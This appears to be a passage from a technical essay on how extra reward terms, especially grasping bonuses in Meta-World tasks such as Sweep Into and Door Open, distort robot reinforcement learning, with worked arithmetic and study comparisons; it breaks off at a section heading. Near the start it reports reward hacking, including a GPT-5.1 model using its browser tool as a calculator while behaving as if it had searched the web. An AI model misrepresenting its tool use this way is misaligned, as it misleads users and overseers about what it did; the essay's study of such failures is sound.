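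The evidence is clearer for CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the score rewards them for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI found that this strategy scored higher than completing the course normally ever could, so the fault lay in the reward, not the learning. The agent had no reward for finishing, so the targets replaced such a reward rather than adding to it.

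A less certain case comes from a language model. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in about 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. A training bonus for using the tool would explain the behaviour, much as a bonus for touching the ball explains the vibrating footballer, but neither work identifies the reward behind it.

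These examples show that a bonus can displace a goal, but not how often this happens. Researchers tend to publish striking failures and rarely write about bonuses that worked as intended.

### Lift Cube over a whole episode

The expert reward for Lift Cube gives up to 2.25 for reaching, gripping and raising the cube. It gives the same 2.25 for success, which also requires the arm to be nearly still. The arm can collect these rewards at every step, so the comparison between holding and finishing applies here too.

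Suppose the point the simulator uses as the gripper's position is 1 centimetre from the centre of the cube. The reaching term is then 1 − tanh(0.05), or about 0.95. The table shows the discounted return of four behaviours at a γ of 0.99, ignoring the time the arm needs to get into position. In one column the episode continues after success, and in the other it ends at success.

| What the arm does | Reward per step | Return if the episode continues | Return if success ends it |
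|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers beside the cube | 0.95 | 95 | 95 |
| Grips the cube on the table | 1.20 | 120 | 120 |
| Holds the cube at full height but keeps shaking | 2.20 | 220 | 220 |
| Holds the cube at full height and keeps still | 2.25 | 225 | 2.25 |

If the episode continues, keeping still is the best policy, but its return is only about 2% higher than that of shaking. If coming to rest carried a 3% risk of losing all further reward, for example because the arm might knock the cube off the table and out of reach, shaking would have the higher expected return.

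If success ends the episode, the arm earns more by never finishing. Keeping still earns 2.25 once, while shaking earns 2.20 at every step, which is worth 14.7 even at a γ of 0.85. The reward code is the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from whether success ends the episode.

None of the three terms is extra in this task. Even a reward for a necessary step can therefore make stalling the best policy, if the arm can keep collecting it and finishing the task adds too little reward.

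A designer could keep the 2.25 per step for success and turn the other three terms into a potential. An arm that starts with its hand half a metre from the cube has an initial potential of about 0.01, and every policy's return would fall by that amount. Shaking at full height would then return −0.01 instead of about 220, while keeping still would still return almost 225.

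## How an extra term misleads learning when the best policy is unchanged

A reward function can rank the right policy first and still lead training to a worse one. Potential-based shaping, for instance, guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that training will find it. Most learning algorithms for robots improve a policy locally. The agent tries small random variations on what it already does, and the algorithm makes those with higher returns more likely. The algorithm can't strengthen a behaviour the agent has never tried, and training stops after a limited number of steps. The result therefore depends on which rewards the agent finds first, as well as on which policy would earn the most.

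### An arm that stops at the grasp

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cube into a hole. The reward function gives 0.25 for every step in which the gripper holds the cube, and 2.25 for every step after the cube is in the hole. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the episode continues indefinitely. The table shows three things the arm might do and the chance that an untrained arm does each in a given episode. These chances are invented but plausible.

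| Behaviour | Reward | Return | Chance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | About 99 in 100 |
| Grip the cube after 20 steps and hold it | 0.25 per step from then on | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Push the cube into the hole in 50 steps | 2.25 per step from then on | 136 | 1 in 10,000 |

Pushing is worth almost seven times as much as holding, so the reward function ranks the behaviours correctly. But the arm initially holds a hundred times as often as it pushes. In their simplest form, policy-gradient algorithms strengthen each behaviour in proportion to its probability times the gap between its return and the average return, which is 0.22 here. For holding, this gives 0.01 × (20 − 0.22), or about 0.20. For pushing, it gives 0.0001 × (136 − 0.22), or about 0.014. The average early update therefore strengthens holding about 15 times as much as pushing, and most actual updates include no pushes.

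Suppose that after 1,000 episodes the arm holds the cube in 95% of episodes and moves as randomly as before in the other 5%. Its chance of a successful push falls to 1 in 200,000 per episode. Over 20,000 episodes in total, it has about an 18% chance of pushing the cube into the hole at least once. Without the grasping term, it would have kept moving at random and had an 86% chance. The arm can't learn to push if it never succeeds, and even one success may not be enough.

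Learning stalls at holding because small changes in the arm's motion either leave the reward at 0.25 or lower it to 0. The higher reward is too many steps away for small changes to reach.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, found a reward that gave better policies higher returns but still led agents to learn worse ones than an alternative did. Their simulated two-jointed arm had to move its fingertip to a target and stay there. That reward, a dense one, subtracted the distance to the target at each step outside it and gave 1 for each step inside. The alternative was a constant −1 per step until the fingertip came almost to rest in the target, which ended the episode. Over 30 runs with each reward, agents learned faster from the dense one, but the policies trained on the constant penalty eventually reached the target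 about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard version.

In the hard version, those policies also earned more of the dense reward than the policies trained on it, so training on the dense reward failed to find policies that scored better on it. The two set-ups ended their episodes differently, which may explain part of the gap. Moving closer to the target is necessary in this task, so we can't tell from this result how often a truly extra term has the same effect.

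### Gates and barriers

In Lift Cube, the arm gets the lifting reward only while it grips the cube. A term like this acts as a gate, because progress made any other way earns little or nothing. Suppose a sweeping task has a reward that rises from 0 to 1 as the cube approaches the hole, but the arm gets only a tenth of it when it isn't gripping the cube. Pushing the cube a tenth of the way then adds 0.01 per step, while dragging it the same distance in the gripper adds 0.1. With a grasping term of 0.25, closing the gripper adds far more than either. Pushing can still be the best policy if it is quick enough, because success earns the same with either method. But random variation in the other terms can easily hide a difference of 0.01, so the agent has hardly any sign that pushing works until the cube drops into the hole.

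A penalty can keep a robot arm away from the object it should learn to use. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 10 and bumping into its housing gives −5, and a beginner presses the button in one attempt out of ten and bumps into the housing in the rest. The average attempt then earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, while staying away earns 0. A practised arm would earn 10, but the beginner first learns to stay away and then gets no more practice.

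Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, observed this in a simulated button-press task when they sharply raised the collision penalties. They used an existing algorithm that trains several policies at once and rewards them for differing from one another. With the higher penalties, the policies never touched the button and earned returns close to zero.

Braun and colleagues then showed that the penalties hadn't made staying away the best policy. Their method first searches over whole movements, described as smooth curves, and then trains policies on both the best movements and the policies' own attempts. Under the same raised penalties, every policy trained this way pressed the button, and the returns were much higher. The failure therefore came from learning, at least on this one task. The original algorithm also rewards variety, so the test doesn't show how large a penalty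 would stop an ordinary agent.

Penalties for effort can do similar damage. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of simulated robot hands on four tasks, with and without penalties for torque and energy use. They intended the penalties to make the movements smoother, and scaled them to the size of each task's reward. They trained each version five times on each task, for 20,000 episodes per run.

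| Task | Success without added penalties | Success with added penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing and catching an object | 74% | 63% |
| Handing over an object | 83% | 78% |
| Opening a bottle | 63% | 0% |
| Handling a pen | 66% | 38% |
| Average | 71% | 45% |

The average drop was 26 percentage points, more than a third of the original success rate. More than half of that drop came from the bottle task, where the hands kept their fingers almost straight and couldn't twist the cap. The differences in the throwing and handover tasks were well within the spread between runs. The penalties also failed to make the hands move naturally.

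Unlike Braun and colleagues, Ding and colleagues didn't check whether a policy that opened the bottle would have earned a higher return under the penalised reward, so the penalties may have changed the best policy or only kept training from finding it.

### Weights and value estimates

Learning algorithms usually add all the reward terms together before they update the policy. Each term has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would increase that term fastest. The update follows the sum of these gradients, so a large term can outweigh a small one.

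Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its reward has a grasping term with gradient (4, 0) and a pushing term with gradient (−1, 1). The update follows their sum, (3, 1). The dot product of this update with the pushing gradient is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, which is negative, so the update makes pushing worse. If the grasping term's weight were cut to a quarter, the sum would be (0, 1) and pushing would improve. Easy terms tend to have larger gradients early in training, because the agent already earns them often enough for the algorithm to detect what increases them.

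*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) measured such conflicts in 13 tasks from IsaacLab, a robot simulator. It compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a modified version that removed the part of a penalty or style term's gradient that opposed the gradient of a task term. The modified version raised the return by 4.6% on average, and tended to help more where there was more conflict. The gain was only 1% for lifting a cube and 0.25% for opening a drawer, the two tasks most similar to those with grasping terms. However, Munn and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers had tuned its rewards extensively for PPO.

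The gain was about 80% in a less polished task, in which a humanoid robot had to run while meeting up to four added goals, such as a certain stride length or hip height. Ordinary PPO tended to settle on policies that served a single reward term, usually the one for running. So one term can crowd out the others, but it may be the term for the main task rather than an extra one.

Value estimates can add to the problem. Many algorithms train a second network to predict the return from each state, and use its predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, so the reward terms that vary most have the most influence. Suppose the grasping term gives returns a standard deviation of 10, and the term for moving the cube varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 100 and 0.25, so a network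 that predicts the grasping rewards perfectly and ignores the cube's movement accounts for 99.75% of the variance. Training then has little error left to correct, and the agent has a poor basis for telling a good push from a bad one.

Munn and colleagues also tried giving each term its own value estimate, without removing conflicts between gradients. This raised returns by 2.1% on the IsaacLab tasks but lowered them by 12% on two tasks with added goals. The arithmetic showing how an extra term can mislead learning is sound, but there is little evidence here that this does much harm in practice.

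### What the extra terms buy

Without extra terms, agents often don't learn a task at all, as Chopra and colleagues found when they trained policies from scratch with a reward only for success. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) similarly reports that PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm, never succeeded at a task called Unlock. The method that did succeed, in 88% of attempts, scored its policies by how closely they met a formal description of the task, which is also a form of graded guidance. A biased term that leads to slow or clumsy success is therefore worth using when the agent would otherwise fail completely.

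The grasping term can also help the arm learn in the cube example. Suppose the hole is so far away that a random push succeeds only once in ten million episodes. The arm will then almost certainly never push the cube in, with or without the term. But suppose an arm that has learned to hold the cube drags it into the hole by chance in one episode out of a hundred. Over the remaining 19,000 episodes, it would succeed about 190 times and could learn from those successes. It might never discover that pushing is faster, but without the grasping term it would almost certainly have learned nothing.

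The same term can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on whether the goal is easier to reach from the behaviour it rewards. In Open Drawer, the arm can pull the handle as soon as it has gripped it, but gripping a cube is less useful if the arm then has to let go and start again.

Guidance can also be temporary, which leaves the agent free to abandon its initial method once the guidance ends. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) tested PPO on deliberately simplified, sparse rewards, and PPO alone often failed to learn anything useful. Occasional suggestions from a pretrained robot policy raised its success rate on every task, and performance often kept improving after the suggestions stopped.

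### When success alone is enough

Vasan and colleagues estimated that an untrained agent can learn without extra terms if it succeeds by chance about ten times in 20,000 steps. Using this rule of thumb, they trained four real robots from scratch on camera images in two to three hours each, with a reward of −1 per step. For episodes of 200 steps, the rule means one success in ten episodes. The arm in the first cube example succeeds in only one episode in 10,000, which is a thousand times less often.

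A policy that has already learned from demonstrations can start well above that level. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) further trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, on simulated two-armed tasks with success as the only reward. The table shows average success on five tasks for models trained on different numbers of demonstrations.

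| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The training method compares eight attempts at a time and learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If training attempts succeed as often as test attempts, a policy with a 28.2% success rate produces a mixed group about 93% of the time, while a policy with a 1.2% success rate does so only about 9% of the time. In one task, picking up two bottles, the policy started at 1.2% after 100 demonstrations, and training raised its success rate only to 4.3%.

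In another task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, lifting it and putting it down, but after training with a reward only for success, it pushed the can into place instead. Successful pushing and grasping earned the same reward. The experiment didn't include a comparison run with a grasping bonus, but it shows that a robot can abandon an unnecessary grasp when the reward doesn't favour grasping.

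Success-only training can also work on real robots, but the result depends on the starting policy. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) left a pretrained policy unchanged and trained a second one in simulation to steer it towards its better actions and make small corrections. Average success on eight tasks with a real robot hand rose from 37.8% to 89.9%. When the method started from a policy for grasping bottles, it reached 67% at picking up a carrot, because that policy sometimes made the necessary pinching movement even before this training. The method failed when it started from a policy for grasping cups, which never pinched.

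Success alone also leaves out much that a designer may care about. When Yu and colleagues let an algorithm change the policy freely in simulation, the robot learned to strike the table hard and trap a ball it was supposed to push. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no result also doesn't distinguish a quick success from a slow one, so its method estimates the chance of success and the speed of progress separately. Using one result per attempt, the method raised success rates on three two-handed tasks from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88%, and 12% to 38%.

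Even a pretrained policy may need denser feedback. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) found that training with a reward only for success did not improve performance on three simulated kitchen tasks and two of three real-robot tasks. When they added a reward for states and actions more common in the agent's earlier successes than in its failures, success on the kitchen tasks quickly rose to about 90%. Success-only training did work with a large pretrained model that already succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts, but it took about twice as many steps to reach 90% as with the added reward.

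This added reward favours pushing if pushing has worked and grasping has not, because it does not treat grasping specially. Tsao and colleagues also proved that, when the same action in the same state always has the same effect, any policy that is best under the combined reward is also best at completing the task.

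## How grasping terms entered the Meta-World benchmark

Meta-World's 50 tasks include opening a door, assembling parts and sweeping a cube into a hole (Sweep Into). Researchers mostly use the benchmark to compare algorithms that learn many tasks with one policy. Its designers wrote two sets of rewards for these tasks, and both times they reused ideas from picking up and placing an object in other tasks. This is most likely how a grasping term got into the reward for Sweep Into.

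The arm is a model of the Sawyer industrial robot with a two-fingered gripper. At each step the policy outputs four numbers, three to move the hand and one to set the fingers. It receives 39 numbers, which McLean and colleagues list as the hand's position, the gripper's opening, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the goal's position. The policy gets no direct reading of whether the gripper is holding something.

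Some tasks, such as closing a door or a drawer, need only a push, while others, such as assembly, need a grasp. McLean and colleagues group drawer opening with tasks that combine the two. The designers had to decide for each task how much of a grasp to reward, and they couldn't infer this from the success test, which usually checks only where the object ends up.

### One reward cut down for many tasks

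The designers began with a single reward, for a task in which the arm picks up an object and carries it over a wall to a goal. It led the arm through a fixed sequence:

1. Move the open gripper above the object.
2. Lower the gripper.
3. Close the gripper once it is near enough, and remember having done so.
4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Descend to the goal.

For other tasks they removed the steps that seemed unnecessary. The task of reaching a point in space, for instance, kept only the reward for approaching the goal. McLean and colleagues report that the resulting rewards worked reasonably well for some tasks, but that optimising others never produced a policy with a high success rate. They don't say whether the best policy under those rewards was bad or whether training failed to find a good one.

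Extra terms are likely when a designer writes a reward by starting from a complete sequence, such as pick-and-place, and deleting steps. The grasp term stays in unless the designer notices that the task doesn't need it, whereas a designer starting from an empty file would need a reason to add it. The reward may still train a working policy with the unneeded term left in.

The third step also made the reward depend on whether the gripper had closed earlier, so two identical scenes could earn different rewards. A policy that receives only the current state can't distinguish between them.

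The designers later replaced these rewards with a second set without documenting the change. Researchers kept comparing results from both sets as if they came from the same benchmark. A setting now lets users choose between the two, as the Farama Foundation explains in *Reward Functions*, a page of the benchmark's documentation.

### Aims of the second version

The designers wrote 50 mostly separate rewards for version 2, and McLean and colleagues list four aims for them. PPO should be able to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. The rewards should be "minimally opinionated", so that no arm movement is obviously due to the reward rather than the success criterion. They should also have similar scales across tasks and depend only on the current state, which rules out the memory in the old third step.

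The designers found it hard to meet the first three aims together. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. The rewards contained little about avoiding obstacles and nothing explicit about the order of steps, but a lot about what the designers called bottleneck states. McLean and colleagues give the example of an object held in the gripper.

A bottleneck state is much the same as a landmark. Holding the object is a bottleneck state when the arm has to carry it over a wall, but not in Sweep Into, where pushing also works. By the designers' own standard, then, a reward for grasping in Sweep Into favors one method over another that also works. The account of version 2 gives no reason for including a grasping reward in this task. It does mention that using similar conditions in different tasks helped keep the 50 rewards consistent. Such reuse would explain the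 grasping term even if nobody had judged that sweeping requires a grasp.

The first aim also conflicted with the second. If PPO did badly on a task, the designers added conditions to the reward until PPO performed as well as they wanted. This is a sensible way to get a benchmark working, but it selects conditions for their effect on PPO. A condition that makes early training easier stays in, whether or not the task requires it. Once PPO reaches the target, the designers have little reason to test which conditions are unnecessary by removing them.

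The scale of the rewards is a clear example of fitting a reward to an algorithm. The designers multiplied every reward by 10, raising the maximum per step from 1 to 10, and McLean and colleagues report that performance was significantly better. This scaling doesn't change how policies rank by return, so the improvement can only have come from the way PPO learns. A different algorithm, or PPO with different settings, might have led the designers to another scale and perhaps to other terms.

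The rewards can also suit algorithms other than PPO. The multi-task learning methods that McLean and colleagues tested build on SAC, and all of them did better with version 2 than with version 1.

### Combining conditions with fuzzy logic

In ordinary logic, a condition such as "the cube is at the goal" is either true or false. Fuzzy logic gives it a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Each version 2 reward is a combination of such conditions, most of them about the positions of the hand and the objects. A condition has the value 1 when the scene meets it, and the value falls gradually as the scene moves further from meeting it. The usual curve in the benchmark's code is

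s(x) = 1 / (1 + 9x²),

where x is the distance outside the permitted range, divided by a margin that the designer chooses. At a distance equal to the margin, the value is 0.1. Beyond that it keeps falling but never reaches 0, so even an arm that is far away earns slightly more for moving closer.

To reward either of two conditions, the designers added them with weights. To reward both together, they used the *Hamacher product*:

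H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab).

The Hamacher product is 0 if either value is 0, and 1 if both are 1. In between, it is larger than the ordinary product. If both values are 0.1, the ordinary product is 0.01, but the Hamacher product is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.05. A policy that meets both conditions poorly early in training therefore still gets a usable reward signal.

The result is never larger than the smaller of the two values. And if one value is 1, the result equals the other:

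H(a, 1) = a / (a + 1 − a) = a.

A condition that the scene already meets has no effect on the reward. McLean and colleagues consider this a way to keep rewards from being opinionated. Suppose a designer adds a condition to keep the hand out of a small zone where it would jam against a handle. The condition equals 1 almost everywhere, so it changes the reward only near that zone.

Unlike a keep-out condition, a grasping condition is far from true when the episode begins. If the arm pushes the cube with closed fingers, the condition stays far from true and lowers the reward until the cube is in the hole. An unnecessary grasping condition is therefore not harmless in the way a keep-out zone is.

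### The Sweep Into reward

The reward for Sweep Into uses two values. The first, P, measures how close the cube is to its target. It is 1 when the cube is within 5 centimetres and otherwise follows the curve above, with the cube's starting distance as the margin. The second, G, is the grasping score. In the benchmark's code, the reward is

R = 2G + 6H(G, P),

unless the cube is within 5 centimetres of the target, in which case the reward is 10. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, a study of rewards learned partly from preferences, print the formula with a weight of 2 on both terms. The difference affects the size of the reward but not its structure.

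G measures position, not force or lifting. It rises as the hand lines up with the cube and the two finger pads move to either side of it. It reaches 1 when the pads have closed almost to the cube's sides, even if the cube never leaves the table. An open hand with the cube between its fingers already earns about half of G, so an arm that sweeps the cube along this way does fairly well. Sweeping the cube by pushing from behind with closed fingers does badly, because both pads are then on the same side of the cube.

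The table compares the two methods for a cube that starts 25 centimetres from the target and has to travel 20 centimetres. It assumes that G is 0.1 when the hand is away from the cube or pushing it with closed fingers.

| Scene | G | P | Reward with weights 2 and 6 | Reward with weights 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand away from the cube, cube at the start | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Closed fingers have pushed the cube halfway | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
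| Cube gripped at the start | 1 | 0.15 | 2.90 | 2.30 |
| Cube gripped and dragged halfway | 1 | 0.41 | 4.46 | 2.82 |
| Cube in the hole | any | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With either set of weights, an arm that grips the cube and stays still receives several times as much reward per step as an arm that has pushed the cube halfway to the hole. Much of the difference comes from the first term, 2G, which rewards the grip even if the cube never moves.

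The second term also limits the reward for progress when G is low. Because H(G, P) can't exceed G, a pushing arm with a G of 0.1 can get at most 0.6 from this term, however close the cube is to the hole. With the weights in the code, moving the cube halfway adds 1.56 per step for an arm that grips it, about eleven times the 0.14 for an arm that pushes it. Deleting the 2G term would remove the direct reward for gripping but not this limit.

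Meta-World episodes continue after success, so an arm that gets the cube into the hole can receive a reward of 10 at every remaining step, compared with 2.9 per step for holding the cube at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, the discounted totals are 1,000 and 290. Holding the cube is therefore not the best policy here, unlike in the cases where success gave a single reward and ended the episode.

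The grasping term can still change which kind of sweep earns the most reward. Suppose one arm pushes the cube in after 50 steps, earning 0.6 per step until then and 10 per step afterward. Another takes 20 steps to grip the cube, also at 0.6 per step, and 40 more to drag it in, at an average of 3.5. After 60 steps the pushing arm has collected 50 × 0.6 + 10 × 10 = 130, and the gripping arm 20 × 0.6 + 40 × 3.5 = 152. From then on they earn the same. The slower method therefore earns more in total, even with a discount factor of 0.99. But both arms succeed, so the success rate wouldn't reflect this difference. If the grasping term lowers success on Sweep Into, it is more likely to do so by misleading the agent during training.

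Cao and colleagues trained agents on the Sweep Into task from preference labels that a program derived from the benchmark's reward. After a million steps and 5,000 labels, PEBBLE, an established method of learning from preferences, had a success rate of 38%. The researchers then started with a simple reward that decreased as the hand got farther from the cube and the cube got farther from the goal. They used the labels only to learn a correction to this reward, and the success rate rose to 96%.

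The starting reward had no grasping term, but the labels still came from the benchmark's reward. A very high success rate is therefore possible even when the labels favour grasping. Such labels may still do harm, since the two distances could have made up for a bias in them. But most of PEBBLE's failures in this test disappeared with the grasping term still in place, which suggests that too little guidance did more harm than the term. This bears on the result that made Wang and colleagues suspect the grasping term.

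### High reward for a door left ajar

The grasping term in Door Open, another Meta-World task, is cruder. The arm has to pull a door open by its handle, and the code gives it

R = 2H(A, C) + 8D,

again replaced by 10 on success. A measures how well the hand is placed at the handle, and D how far the door has opened. C is the strength of the policy's command to close the gripper. The command counts even if the fingers close on nothing.

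Here the gate applies only to the smaller part of the reward. An arm that opens the door without closing its gripper can still receive the full value of D, so closing the gripper adds a modest bonus but is not required for progress.

The reward for progress can be more misleading. D rises by 0.2 once the door has turned by about 2 degrees, so an arm that holds its fingers shut at the handle and leaves the door slightly ajar earns close to 4 out of a possible 10 per step. Over a 500-step episode, that adds up to almost 2,000 points with a success rate of zero. An arm that moves the door to just short of the required position earns even more, but the episode still counts as a failure.

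Someone who watched only the return during training might think such a policy was making good progress. A return of 2,000 could come from an arm that leaves the door ajar in every episode, or from one that opens it fully in some episodes and does nothing in the rest. These problems need different corrections, and checking the success rate is enough to distinguish them.

The same arithmetic shows why a low success rate alone doesn't prove that a grasping term is at fault. In Door Open, most of the reward for leaving the door ajar comes about equally from the closed gripper and the slight opening of the door. The task requires opening the door, so the reward for opening it isn't an extra term, but it is too large for so little progress.

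### Comparing the two versions

McLean and colleagues trained several methods on both versions of the rewards. Three of the methods differ in how they share a neural network between tasks. Soft Modularization sends each task through its own mixture of shared modules. PaCo combines a shared set of parameters with parameters specific to each task. MOORE keeps several shared representations and forces them to differ from one another. The table gives percentage success rates on a set of 10 tasks and on all 50. Each rate is an average over ten runs that leaves out the best and worst quarters.

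| Method | 10 tasks, version 1 | 10 tasks, version 2 | 50 tasks, version 1 | 50 tasks, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

Every method did better with version 2. The gains on ten tasks were between 13 and 47 percentage points, large enough to change published rankings. An earlier comparison reported 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, but MOORE's figure came from version 2 rewards and Soft Modularization's from version 1. When both used version 2, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead. The gains were smaller on 50 tasks, and MOORE's 50-task figure is uncertain because the same work reports it as 65.3% in one place and 72.0% in another.

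The designers set out to make version 2 less opinionated, but they also changed the scale of the rewards, so this may not be evidence against opinionated rewards. For the pick-and-place task, version 1 rewards range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while version 2 rewards range from 0 to 10. The scale also varied more between tasks in version 1. A network that predicts returns for ten tasks at once therefore learns mostly about the tasks with the largest rewards, just as a large reward term can outweigh a small one within a single task.

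McLean and colleagues favour this explanation, and their measurements fit it. They tracked a simpler SAC-based method during training and found that it had much lower prediction errors and a higher success rate with version 2. Lower rewards would produce lower squared errors even if this explanation were wrong, so the size of the errors alone is only weak evidence for it.

Better evidence comes from their tests of meta-learning, in which an agent practises on some tasks and then has to adapt quickly to new ones. MAML, which looks for a starting policy that needs only a few updates to adapt, did no better with version 2 than with version 1. The researchers say their implementation fits its return estimates directly to each batch of attempts, which controls the size of its updates whatever the scale of the rewards. RL², which feeds past rewards into the policy at their raw size, did much worse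 with version 1.

The version 1 rewards hurt the methods that were exposed to the change of scale, but not MAML. This suggests that the rewards' content was not the main problem, since it should have affected MAML too. The evidence is not strong, however, because MAML and RL² had modest success rates on the new tasks even with version 2, so a moderate effect of the rewards' content could have gone unnoticed.

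The comparison also did not separate rewards with grasping terms from rewards without them. Both versions reward closing the gripper around an object, and version 2 does so in Sweep Into and other tasks. In version 2, the designers also dropped the fixed order of steps and the memory of past grasps, and rewrote nearly every formula. To measure the effect of the grasping term G in Sweep Into, an experimenter would have to remove it from both places where it appears in the version 2 reward, keep the success reward and overall scale the same, and train the same algorithm on the original and modified rewards.

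## The Sweep Into experiment and its explanation

The evidence that a grasping term did harm in Sweep Into comes from a single comparison by Wang and colleagues. Robot arms trained on labels from a vision-language model, which judged images by a one-line text goal, did better than arms trained on labels computed from the benchmark's own reward. They wrote that they "suspect" the grasping term caused the difference, but they reported no run without it.

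### How the arms learned

Their method, RL-VLM-F, starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model. In Sweep Into, the arm practises for 4,000 steps while the program stores an image of every step. The program then sends 40 random pairs of the stored images to the VLM for labelling. It trains the reward model on the labels, recalculates the reward of every stored step and continues to train the policy with SAC. The limit for this task was 20,000 labels, which an arm would reach only after 2 million steps.

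For each pair, the VLM first describes both images and compares them with the goal. It then receives that exchange in a second query and replies with a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference or the first response is uncertain. The program drops pairs labeled −1. When Wang and colleagues asked for the number in a single query instead, performance fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

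The prompt was the same for every task except for the goal, which for Sweep Into was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". The policy received the benchmark's usual 39 numbers as input, while the reward model received only an image.

Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks, with five runs of each method. Three came from Meta-World: Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into. In the others, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, fold a cloth, straighten a rope or move a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini-Pro supplied the labels for every task except cloth folding, where GPT-4V did better. Newer models have long superseded both, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current VLMs. However, a bias from the grasping term wouldn't depend on the VLM, because code produced the labels in the comparison group.

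On all seven tasks, the text goal led to better results than four other ways of getting a reward from images and text, such as asking the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1. It did about as well as labels from the hand-written rewards on five tasks, worse on cloth folding, and better on Sweep Into.

The text goal's one win in seven tasks could be luck. If the two kinds of labels were equally good everywhere, and a statistical test had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the text goal on each task, 30% of such studies would still show the text goal winning at least one task. Wang and colleagues plotted averages and standard errors over the five runs, and looked for an explanation only after seeing the result.

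### The argument behind the suspicion

Wang and colleagues explained their suspicion in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The hand-written reward pays for grasping the cube.
2. The arm can sweep the cube into the hole without grasping it.
3. Labels computed from the reward therefore favour a gripped cube, even over a cube that is nearer the hole.
4. Arms trained on these labels succeed less often as a result.
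5. Labels based on the text goal have no such bias.

The reward formula confirms the first premise, since the grasping score G appears in both terms. The success test supports the second. Yu, Quillen and colleagues count an episode of Sweep Into as a success when the cube is within 5 centimetres of the target. In two other tasks, where the robot pushes or pulls an object with a stick, their success test also requires the robot to be holding the stick, so they evidently required a grasp when they wanted one.

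The fifth premise also holds, for a stronger reason than the wording of the goal. Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the Meta-World images, so the VLM couldn't have favoured a grip, because none was visible. The argument therefore depends on how the hand-written reward affects the labels and how those labels affect the policy.

### What the labels prefer

Before the cube reaches the target, the benchmark's code gives the reward

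R = 2G + 6H(G, P),

where P measures how close the cube is to the target and H is the Hamacher product, ab / (a + b − ab). Suppose one image shows a well-gripped cube far from the hole, with G = 0.9 and P = 0.2. The Hamacher product is 0.18 / 0.92, or about 0.196, so the reward is 1.8 + 1.17 = 2.97. A second image shows a cube that is barely gripped but nearer, with G = 0.1 and P = 0.6. Here the product is 0.06 / 0.64, or about 0.094, and the reward is 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76. The program labels the first image as better, although its cube is farther from the hole.

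For a cube that starts 25 centimetres from the target, these values of P correspond to distances of about 22 and 12 centimetres. The table gives the reward for all four combinations.

| | Far cube (P = 0.2) | Near cube (P = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Barely gripped (G = 0.1) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Well gripped (G = 0.9) | 2.97 | 5.18 |

With the published weights of 2 on both terms, the two images score 2.19 and 0.39, so the label is the same.

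The bias affects more than a few pairs. With G at 0.1, the reward can't exceed 0.8 until the cube is within 5 centimetres of the target. With G at 0.5 and P at 0.15, an open hand around a cube that hasn't moved gets a reward of about 1.8. The labels therefore favour this half-finished grip over a cube that closed fingers have pushed almost to the target.

Müller and Kudenko describe the same conflict in general terms. If one image shows a firm grip and the other shows more progress but a lost grip, the right label depends on which the annotator values more. When they computed labels for their own tests, they compared the object's distance from its goal first and used the gripper's distance from the object only to break ties. Under this rule, the image with the cube nearer its goal is preferred.

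The third premise therefore holds for partial progress but not for success. A scene with the cube in the hole gets a reward of 10, more than any other scene, so it always ranks first in the labels.

### How labels shrink the reward for success

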